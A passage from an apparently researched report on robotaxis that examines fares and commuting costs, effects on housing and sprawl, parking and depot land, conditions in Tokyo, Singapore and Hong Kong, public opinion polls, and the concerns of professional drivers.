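The robotaxi fares come from three sources. Quartz reports a median price of $3.25 a mile for ride-hailing with a human driver and an S&P Global projection that robotaxis will cost over 60% less, or about $1.30 a mile. Templeton expects fares below 60 cents a mile. The last row uses Larson and Zhao's fleet.

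| Way of travelling | Fare or running cost | Cost of time | Total | Cost of one more mile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving an ordinary car | $7 | $20 | $27 | $0.90 |
| Private driverless car | $7 | $8 | $15 | $0.50 |
| Robotaxi at $3.25 a mile | $98 | $8 | $106 | $3.52 |
| Robotaxi at $1.30 a mile | $39 | $8 | $47 | $1.57 |
| Robotaxi at $0.60 a mile | $18 | $8 | $26 | $0.87 |
| Robotaxi at Larson and Zhao's price | $11 | $8 | $19 | $0.63 |

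At $3.25 a mile, a month of commuting would cost $3,900 in fares, nearly twice the rent on the example's most expensive home. Long rides usually cost less per mile than short ones, so the true figure would be lower, but even $1,950 a month would be unaffordable. For this worker, an extra mile by robotaxi is cheaper than driving only if the fare is below about 63 cents a mile, and above that fare robotaxis don't flatten the rent curve.

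The table leaves out the cost of owning a car because it hardly depends on the length of the commute, but that cost does affect who would give up a car. Zakharenko cites a federal estimate that owning a car costs about $500 a month before any driving, in 2009 prices. At $1.30 a mile, a commuter who lives three miles from work would pay $156 a month in robotaxi fares and could save money by selling the car. At 30 miles, the fares would be $1,560. Robotaxis at that price would give people a reason to live close to work, especially where parking at home is expensive.

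Long commutes are also hard for operators to serve efficiently. Most commuters travel in the same direction at the same time, so a car that takes someone 30 miles into San Francisco at 8 a.m. may have to drive back empty for the next passenger. Zakharenko assumed that commuters would own their cars, partly because they share a rush hour. In California, the freeway ban also makes such commutes impractical for now.

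Waymo's current service could therefore do little to encourage sprawl, even with many more cars. Private driverless cars are the larger risk for sprawl, as they are for traffic. A law on robotaxi fares would not affect them, but a charge on distance driven would.

### What happened with highways and Uber

Highways are the closest precedent for the private driverless car, since both make a long drive less of a burden. In *Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (2007), Nathaniel Baum-Snow studied the American interstates built after 1950. Between 1950 and 1990, the population of central cities fell by 17%, while that of whole metropolitan areas grew by 72%. Like Duranton and Turner, he used an early national highway plan to isolate the effect of the roads. He found that each new highway through a central city reduced its population by about 18%. Without the interstates, central cities would have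 grown by about 8%. Gelauff and colleagues cite a similar finding for Europe.

Highways let people travel farther in the same time, whereas driverless cars make the time less tiresome. Highways also helped employers move out, which reinforced the effect on where people live. The precedent supports the direction that the models predict for private cars, but the 18% figure is not a forecast. The change also took decades because developers had to build the suburbs first.

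Uber and Lyft are more like robotaxis, and they seem to have had the opposite effect. In *Transportation Technology and Gentrification*, Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2024) used data from 2009 to 2019 to compare American metropolitan areas that had the apps with those that did not yet have them. In the four years after the apps arrived, house prices in urban districts rose by an average of 9% and rents by 6%, while the suburbs changed little.

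Richer, younger people without children moved in, often to cheaper districts next to expensive ones. Homeowners benefited and fell behind on their debts less often. Tenants were more likely to leave, and their late payments rose by 42%.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that New York's Second Avenue Subway extension raised property prices by 8%, and a taxi app seems unlikely to have had a larger effect on whole urban districts than a new subway line had on its surroundings. The apps also spread while well-paid young people were moving into city centres anyway, though the researchers controlled for local trends and found that the timing of the apps' arrival depended mainly on a city's population. Agarwal and colleagues also found a reversal of about 2% in urban rents in Austin when Uber and Lyft temporarily withdrew in 2016, which supports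 the direction of the main result but suggests a smaller effect.

Simulations of shared driverless cars often show households moving farther out instead. For Austin, Wellik and Kockelman projected 5.6% fewer households inside the city and 6.2% more outside it than without the cars. *Residential Location Choice in the Era of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, in a simulation of Atlanta, younger people moved farther out, though still within 25 miles of the centre, while older people moved closer in to avoid long waits. The Atlanta result depends on commuting costs falling, and ride-hailing has not lowered them for most commuters.

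Whichever way people move, poorer people may lose. Agarwal and colleagues found that richer people raised rents in poorer urban districts. *Who benefits from autonomous vehicles?* (Candia, 2026) modelled a city where only highly skilled workers could afford a driverless car. These workers moved to the outskirts and raised housing prices for the less skilled people already living there. In the Dutch model, highly educated people gained up to four times as much as those with little education, largely because they commute the farthest.

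### Parking land and depots

Parking takes up a lot of land in many American downtowns. Larson and Zhao put the usual range at 20% to 40% of city centres. Zakharenko reports that it covers half of downtown Buffalo, more than half of downtown Albuquerque and a third of Denver's business district. If people gave up their cars, or their cars drove themselves elsewhere to park, landowners could build on that land.

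The gain would depend on what replaced the car parks. In Larson and Zhao's model, putting offices and other businesses on the land raised earnings by 4%, because each worker had more space and equipment. Household welfare rose by 8%, twice as much as when housing replaced the car parks. Building housing had the separate benefit of making the city more compact. These are long-run results for a city where everyone has a driverless car, so they don't describe what a few thousand robotaxis would do.

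There is no good evidence yet that robotaxi riders are selling their cars, so robotaxis have not been shown to free up any parking. Cities can also act on parking without robotaxis. In 2018, San Francisco's supervisors voted to stop requiring developers to provide parking in new buildings.

For now, robotaxis add to the demand for land. Operators want depots close to their customers, to shorten the empty drive to the first pickup. Eskenazi (2026) points out in *Are autonomous vehicles and San Francisco development on a collision course?* that the same sites would suit housing. The total area is small: at Zakharenko's 31 square metres per parked car, Waymo's 1,200 Bay Area cars would fill about nine acres. At 100 homes an acre, that land could hold about 900 homes, compared with the roughly 82,000 that California wants San Francisco to plan for by 2031. Charging and cleaning would take more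 space, but not enough to affect rents across the city. A depot can still matter a great deal to its block, particularly if it takes the site of a planned apartment building.

A city could ease the conflict by allowing depots in existing garages or under new homes. Moving depots to the outskirts would save central land, but the cars would drive more miles without passengers.

### Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong

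Li and colleagues exclude cities such as Tokyo and Hong Kong from their conclusions because their model has no public transport. The Dutch model includes public transport, but 64% of Dutch commuters drove. In the three Asian cities, most people get to work without a car, so robotaxis would compete mainly with trains, buses and the walk to the station.

**Tokyo.** About a tenth of Tokyo's workers drive to work. A 1962 law usually requires people who register a car to prove they have an off-street parking space near home, currently within two kilometres. Drivers therefore rent or buy parking separately from their housing, and people without cars don't pay for spaces they don't use. The city has less surplus parking to free up than Denver.

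Private railway companies such as Tokyu built many of Tokyo's suburbs along their own lines, and earn money from the shops and housing around the stations. Employers usually pay for workers' train passes, so for many workers a longer train journey takes more time but costs them nothing extra. They pay higher rent for a short walk to the station.

The standard condition still applies if "distance" means distance from the station. Suppose a flat is a 20-minute walk away instead of five. The extra half hour a day adds up to 10 hours over a month of 20 working days. If the tenant values an hour at ¥1,000, the flat has to be about ¥10,000 a month cheaper. At recent fares, a taxi over that distance costs about ¥700, or ¥28,000 for 40 rides. A robotaxi would have to charge about ¥250 a ride, close to a bus fare, to make the distant flat as attractive as the near one. GO plans to keep its robotaxi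 fares at current taxi levels.

Robotaxis will probably have little effect on where Tokyo's commuters live. They could matter more to older people in hilly suburbs, who travel less often and find the walk to the station harder, but Waymo is starting in the central wards, where stations are close together.

**Singapore.** Nearly 80% of residents live in public housing. The government decides where to build new towns, and has built most of them around railway stations. It sells new flats below market prices on 99-year leases. Cheaper travel could not make Singapore sprawl like an American city, because it is bounded by the sea and the nearest cheap land is across the border in Malaysia. The car quota would also limit the number of private driverless cars.

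Flat prices could still change within a town. Owners sell on an open resale market, where buyers pay more to be near a station. If the Punggol shuttles make it easy to reach the railway from distant blocks, flats in those blocks should gain value relative to those beside the station. The government owns most of the land under public car parks, so it could replace them with homes if fewer residents needed parking.

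**Hong Kong.** Public transport carries about nine in ten trips. The government leases out the land and protects about 40% of it as country parks and other conservation areas, so it controls how far the city spreads. It has also tied housing to the railway. Under its "rail plus property" scheme, the operator MTR can buy the right to develop land at its stations at a price that excludes the value the new line will add. MTR uses the profit from the flats and shops to help pay for the line.

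MTR's profit depends partly on the premium people pay to live at a station. If cheap robotaxis made homes away from the railway nearly as convenient, that premium would shrink, and new lines would be harder to finance. The American models don't include this risk. Tokyo's private railways face a milder form of it. The risk in Hong Kong is remote while only three cars there run without an operator aboard. Robotaxis that take passengers to stations could also bring the railways more customers.

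### How to find out

Waymo gives perhaps 800,000 to 950,000 rides a month in the Bay Area, which has nearly eight million people. That is about one ride per person every eight to ten months, too few to change rents across the region. A study that found a large effect now would probably be measuring the effect of something else, such as hiring by AI companies.

Before a company expands its service area, researchers can record rents on both sides of the boundary. Waymo's expansions have exact dates, so they would allow the kind of comparison Agarwal and colleagues made with Uber and Lyft. The freeway ban of November 2026 allows a test of what happens when service is restricted. If commuters had begun to rely on long robotaxi rides, rents should weaken in the places they commute from, though probably too few had for this to show.

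Fares for long trips would be even more informative. At $1.30 a mile, most people could not afford a 30-mile robotaxi commute. A fare of 50 cents a mile would support the forecasts of sprawl, even if few people had moved yet. Cities could also ask companies how many rides longer than 20 miles begin in the morning rush hour.

Singapore may be the easiest place to detect an early effect, because its housing agency publishes the price, block and size of every public flat resold. Punggol's free shuttles opened in April 2026, so researchers could compare how resale prices changed after that date in blocks beside the new stops and in similar blocks farther away.

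## Do riders, residents and drivers accept robotaxis?

Most people who have ridden in a robotaxi trust it, while most Americans who haven't would be uneasy riding in one. San Francisco voters, who see the cars every day, moved from narrow opposition to clear support within two years. Professional drivers have the most to lose, but pollsters rarely survey them separately, so the evidence about them comes mostly from petitions, lobbying and earnings.

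### What Americans tell pollsters

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% expected to feel little or no comfort as passengers in a driverless car, and only 7% expected to be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

Answers to other questions were milder. Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) found that 56% of 1,542 adults interviewed in July 2025 were unlikely to try a service "such as Waymo" if they had the chance. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 citizens in May 2026, 55% probably or definitely would not want to ride, and 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town, while 31% were in favour. When YouGov asked 1,002 adults to choose between equally priced and equally convenient taxis, 78% picked the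 one with a human driver.

These results can all be true, because somebody might try a robotaxi, feel nervous throughout and still prefer a human driver. But the gap between Pew's 71% and Marist's 56% comes mostly from differences in how the questions were worded.

Polls differ even on how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Gallup found 10% of adults in October 2025 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, put the share at 7% of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. Pew found 5% in February 2026, and YouGov found 4% in May. The share of people who have ever ridden can hardly fall that fast, so the polls must have reached different people, or respondents counted different things. Some may have included a slow shuttle, or a Tesla that steers itself while the driver watches the road.

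It is safer to compare one pollster's answers to one question over time, and those have barely moved.

- Gallup found that 18% of Americans in 2018 thought the roads would be safest with only driverless cars. In 2025 it was 13%.
- JD Power, a market research firm, scores car owners' confidence in self-driving vehicles out of 100. The score was 37 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and April 2026, according to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026).
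- The share who would feel safe as a passenger was 26% in a YouGov round published by April 2025, 25% in a YouGov round published by September and 29% in May 2026. Sampling error could explain those differences.
- AAA, the American motoring club, found that 13% of drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle in 2025, up from 9% the year before, according to Puma, in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. Kelley Blue Book adds that the figure was 15% in 2022, and that AAA surveyed 888 adults in 2025.

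### Does riding raise trust?

Riders and non-riders give very different answers. Guirado, Oum and colleagues surveyed 811 Bay Area residents for *Trust in the wild* (2026), 376 of whom had ridden in a robotaxi. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) compares robotaxi customers with the general population, and InTransition's *Safety Ranks #1 for Consumers of Robotaxis* gives that study's figure for non-riders in cities with robotaxis.

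| Survey | Question | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| Guirado and colleagues | Trust the cars to be safe | 82% | 43–45% |
| JD Power | Confident when riding | 76% | 20% nationally, 34% in robotaxi cities |

Riding might have made these people trust the cars, or people who already trusted them might have been the first to ride. In Pew's data, about 5% of adults had ridden and 40% of those were very comfortable, so very comfortable riders made up 2% of all adults. Very comfortable people who had never ridden made up a little under 5%. So about 30% of very comfortable people had ridden, compared with about 3% of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, people who were already very comfortable would have to be about nine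 times as likely as everyone else to take a ride.

That ratio is high but possible. Batur and Pendyala found that people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education, and adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those over 65. An early JD Power survey of robotaxi customers also suggests that many riders were already willing to ride. According to Self Drive News, 47% became more trusting during the ride, 51% already had strong trust and kept it, and 2% lost some trust.

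Researchers can avoid part of this problem by questioning the same people before and after a ride. For *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people in Guangzhou who had never been in a self-driving car. Each took a 15-kilometre trip across the city in a Pony.ai taxi with nobody at the wheel. Their average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13).

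The same people answered before and after riding, so the rise can't come from differences between groups. But they were volunteers with an average age of 25, two researchers rode with them, and nothing went wrong on any trip. No comparison group filled in the questionnaire twice without riding, so the researchers could not tell how much of the change came from taking part in a study.

Studies of older people have a similar gap. In *Older drivers' experience with automated vehicle technology*, 104 older drivers tried a self-driving shuttle and a driving simulator in random order. Their trust rose, but everyone tried both, so there was no comparison group that tried neither. In *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, 85 older adults also trusted the vehicles more after riding in a shuttle. Their intention to use one rose too, but this increase was no longer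 statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions they tested.

In *Creating inclusive mobility systems*, Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues (2023) noted that earlier studies of rides had no control groups, and ran a randomised online experiment with 799 German residents. Some watched a video of a self-driving car trip, shown as if from inside the car, while the others saw a still picture. Those who watched the video were more willing to use such a car, and the effect was larger among older people. Because participants were assigned at random, existing enthusiasm cannot explain the result. However, the experiment tested a video rather than a real ride, and participants answered within minutes of seeing it.

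The evidence therefore suggests that riding has a modest effect, probably much smaller than the gaps in the table. A decisive experiment would offer free rides to a random half of a group that included reluctant people, then survey the whole group some months later. Waymo could come close to this at little cost when it opens in a new city, by admitting people from its waitlist in random order and surveying both those admitted and those still waiting.

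### People who share San Francisco's streets

The best record of opinion over time comes from GrowSF, a local political group that favours robotaxis. Its polling, described in *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), measured whether voters supported or opposed "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and carry passengers. Support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. The July 2025 poll surveyed 802 voters.

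The poll question is fairly neutral, though its sponsor, GrowSF, takes a side on robotaxis. GrowSF blames part of the early scepticism on incidents involving Cruise (*Everybody loves Waymo*, 2025). The 2023 poll came before Cruise's crash that October, so the crash does not explain the low initial support, though Cruise's departure may have helped opinion recover. In 2025, supporters' most common reason was that the cars drive more safely than people, and 30% of supporters said this in their own words.

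In May 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle polled 1,077 registered voters. According to its article in Mass Transit, a trade magazine, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% took a negative view and 39% had mixed feelings. Self-described progressives were the most critical group, with 25% favourable and 30% against. GrowSF's poll found 67% favourable, but it did not offer a "mixed" answer. Among voters who took a side, about 70% were favourable in both polls. The Chronicle's poll came after the power cut that stalled Waymo's cars in December 2025, so the jam did not cause an obvious loss of support.

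Guirado and colleagues found more trust in the Bay Area, where 61% of their respondents trusted the cars to be safe. They call this 4.7 times the national rate, but nearly half of their sample had ridden in a robotaxi. If only a fifth of residents had, the same answers would put trust at about 52%. The researchers acknowledge that people who like technology may also be more likely to live there. About 45% of passengers worried about a malfunction, compared with 63% of pedestrians and cyclists, but about 55% of every group worried about unpredictable people on the road.

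People can trust robotaxis and still want control over them. In a survey by Batur and Pendyala, three in four Americans said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. People who had ridden in a robotaxi were as likely to say this as people who had not.

That demand was central to the best-known protest. In late October 2025 a Waymo killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a liquor store in the Mission District. Waymo told Mission Local (2025) that the cat ran under the car as it pulled away after a pickup. On 4 November the district's supervisor, Jackie Fielder, introduced a resolution asking the state to let counties vote on driverless cars. Fielder objected that companies "make choices that impact our neighborhoods without our consent", according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025). Union representatives stood beside the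 supervisor at the press conference, according to KQED (2025). Fielder was complaining about who had decided to put the cars there, so pointing out that a human driver might well have killed the cat too does not answer the complaint.

Some people have disabled or destroyed robotaxis. Activists in San Francisco immobilised them in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In February 2024 a crowd in Chinatown smashed and burnt an empty Waymo during Lunar New Year, and in June 2025 protesters in Los Angeles set several more on fire. The fires are poor evidence of what residents think about robotaxis, because the Chinatown crowd had gathered for a holiday and the Los Angeles protests were against immigration raids. According to an analysis that Hubbard cites, the Los Angeles protests reduced ridership in California until September 2025.

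Waymo's weekly rides in California still grew by about 39% between September 2025 and April 2026, a period that included KitKat's death and the power cut. But riders are a minority of residents, so a service can gain customers while other residents turn against it.

Complaints, another measure of acceptance, rose in the third quarter of 2026 even though collisions fell by nearly a third, according to Hubbard. Waymo gave 3% fewer rides that quarter, so higher ridership does not explain the rise. Longer waits, awkward pickup points or blocked driveways might explain it. A breakdown of complaints by subject would show whether they came from customers or neighbours.

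### Evidence from Asia

Comparable polls about robotaxis are scarce in Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong, where few people have had a chance to ride in one. The Punggol shuttles have attracted passengers, but the rides are free and have a safety operator aboard, so ridership is better evidence of curiosity than of acceptance of an empty driver's seat.

There is more evidence from mainland China, though it comes mostly from customers. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) reports an October 2024 survey in Wuhan, apparently of 305 people recruited at robotaxi stops and online. About 66% agreed that robotaxis were safe and 5% disagreed. More than 76% said that seeing more people use them increased their trust. Because people at robotaxi stops are more likely to be customers than objectors, these figures can't show that Chinese residents accept robotaxis more readily than Americans do. *A User-driven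 Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) is based on interviews with 18 riders, 16 of whom had used Apollo Go, so it also leaves out people who only encounter the cars on the street.

One Chinese experiment did study pedestrians. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) paid 33 local people to cross a road without traffic lights as often as they safely could for 20 minutes while Pony.ai robotaxis drove past. The participants' trust in the cars rose, but 31 of the 33 were under 35, and the cars always gave way.

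People who admitted to careless crossing habits tended to trust the cars more, perhaps because the cars made up for their mistakes. If pedestrians in a crowded city learn that robotaxis always stop, more of them may step out and slow the cars down. About one in five Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey would be more willing to cross in front of a self-driving car than a human-driven one.

### People who drive for a living

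Many people besides drivers worry about drivers' jobs. In a May 2026 YouGov poll, 59% chose job losses from a list of possible disadvantages of driverless taxis, the same share as chose technical malfunctions. In a UC San Diego study, about 85% of Americans expected widespread driverless vehicles to eliminate jobs in ride-hailing and delivery. More than 46% expected the income gap to widen, and about 6% expected it to narrow. Behram Wali, who ran the study, warned of "a public backlash" in The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026). He used answers from 4,631 members of Pew's panel. Those answers may be several years old, since Pew asked its panel about driverless cars in 2021.

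Taxi drivers in Wuhan were among the first to compete with a large driverless fleet. In July 2024 a local taxi company asked the city to restrict Apollo Go, arguing that it was taking work from people with few other options. Apollo Go charged as little as 4 yuan for some trips, far less than an ordinary taxi. These fares attracted riders, but they probably alarmed drivers more than the size of the fleet did, since Apollo Go had only a few hundred cars in the city.

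In Hong Kong, taxi owners and drivers have different interests. The city has about 18,000 taxis, a number that has hardly changed since the 1990s, and owners can sell their licences. Urban licences sold for more than HK$7 million at their peak in the mid-2010s and have since lost well over half their value. Many drivers own no licence and rent a taxi by the shift. Robotaxis that didn't need taxi licences would hurt both groups. If the government required robotaxi companies to use existing licences, owners could rent them to Baidu instead of to drivers, and only the drivers would lose. Taxi groups spent years fighting Uber, so they will probably lobby the government about licensing when it starts accepting commercial applications.

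Singapore's promise to retrain drivers depends on new jobs for them, and the most obvious one for a former taxi driver is safety operator. Operators must learn to drive left-hand-drive vehicles and report on how the software performs, according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026). CNA also reports that Grab expects to create hundreds of local jobs as it expands to 50 cars.

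If "hundreds" means at least 200, that is four or more jobs per car, close to the five per vehicle in the trials so far. A company could not employ that many people per car and still compete with ordinary taxis on price, so it will have to remove the safety operators. Retraining drivers as operators would therefore only delay their job losses, unless they could move on to remote monitoring, repairs or depot work, which all need far fewer people per car.

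Tokyo's taxi drivers have less reason to resist robotaxis, because the industry is short of drivers and many are close to retirement. Conflict is still possible over late-night fares, which carry a surcharge, because Waymo's cars will compete for them.

Estimates of job losses are old and uncertain. In 2017 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that self-driving vehicles could eliminate up to 300,000 driving jobs a year in the United States at the peak of adoption. In 2018 a team led by Erica Groshen, a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, estimated that between 1.3 and 2.3 million workers would lose their jobs over about 30 years, or up to roughly 77,000 a year on average. Both estimates include lorry drivers, so neither measures the effect of robotaxis alone.

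Waymo's service probably needs far fewer workers than the drivers it could replace. In February 2026 its cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. At two rides an hour and 40 hours a week, that many rides would take about 5,000 full-time drivers. Waymo had 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, which takes about 300 full-time workers. The real gap is smaller, because this rough comparison leaves out cleaners, mechanics and roadside crews, and counts some trips that no human driver would have been paid to make.

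### The safety record or single incidents?

Americans have not become more confident in driverless cars as Waymo's safety record has grown, and most either don't know that record or don't believe it. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 61% thought a car driven by an average person was safer for a pedestrian at a crossing, and 11% thought a driverless car was. Waymo's cars injure 93% fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, but the poll asked about driverless cars in general, not Waymo's.

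Single incidents can move national opinion quickly. The share of American drivers too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in spring 2018, according to AAA's survey in Automotive Fleet. In March 2018, an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. AAA found about six in ten drivers afraid in 2025, but fear may not have fallen, because the 2025 survey seems to have let people answer that they were unsure, which would lower the share who said they were afraid.

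San Franciscans seem to react less strongly to bad news, perhaps because they can weigh it against what they see every day. InsideEVs describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Cities with robotaxis may have been friendlier to them from the start, so the rise in support within San Francisco, from 44% to 67%, is better evidence. But that rise could have come from Waymo's record, Cruise's departure or people getting used to the cars.

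Safety alone may not persuade everyone to use robotaxis. In a March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans, 53% were unwilling to use them, and many stayed reluctant even when asked to imagine that the cars were completely safe, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*.

Pollsters could separate these explanations by asking the same question every month in cities with and without robotaxis. If support fell after an incident and recovered within a few months while the crash rate stayed the same, the incident would have mattered only briefly. If support rose after a company published good crash figures, even in places where nobody could ride, the figures would be changing people's minds. GrowSF or the Chronicle could repeat its question now to measure the effect of California's freeway ban. Tokyo has until 2027 to run a first poll before Waymo carries passengers, and Singapore has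 until 2028. Both should survey taxi drivers separately.
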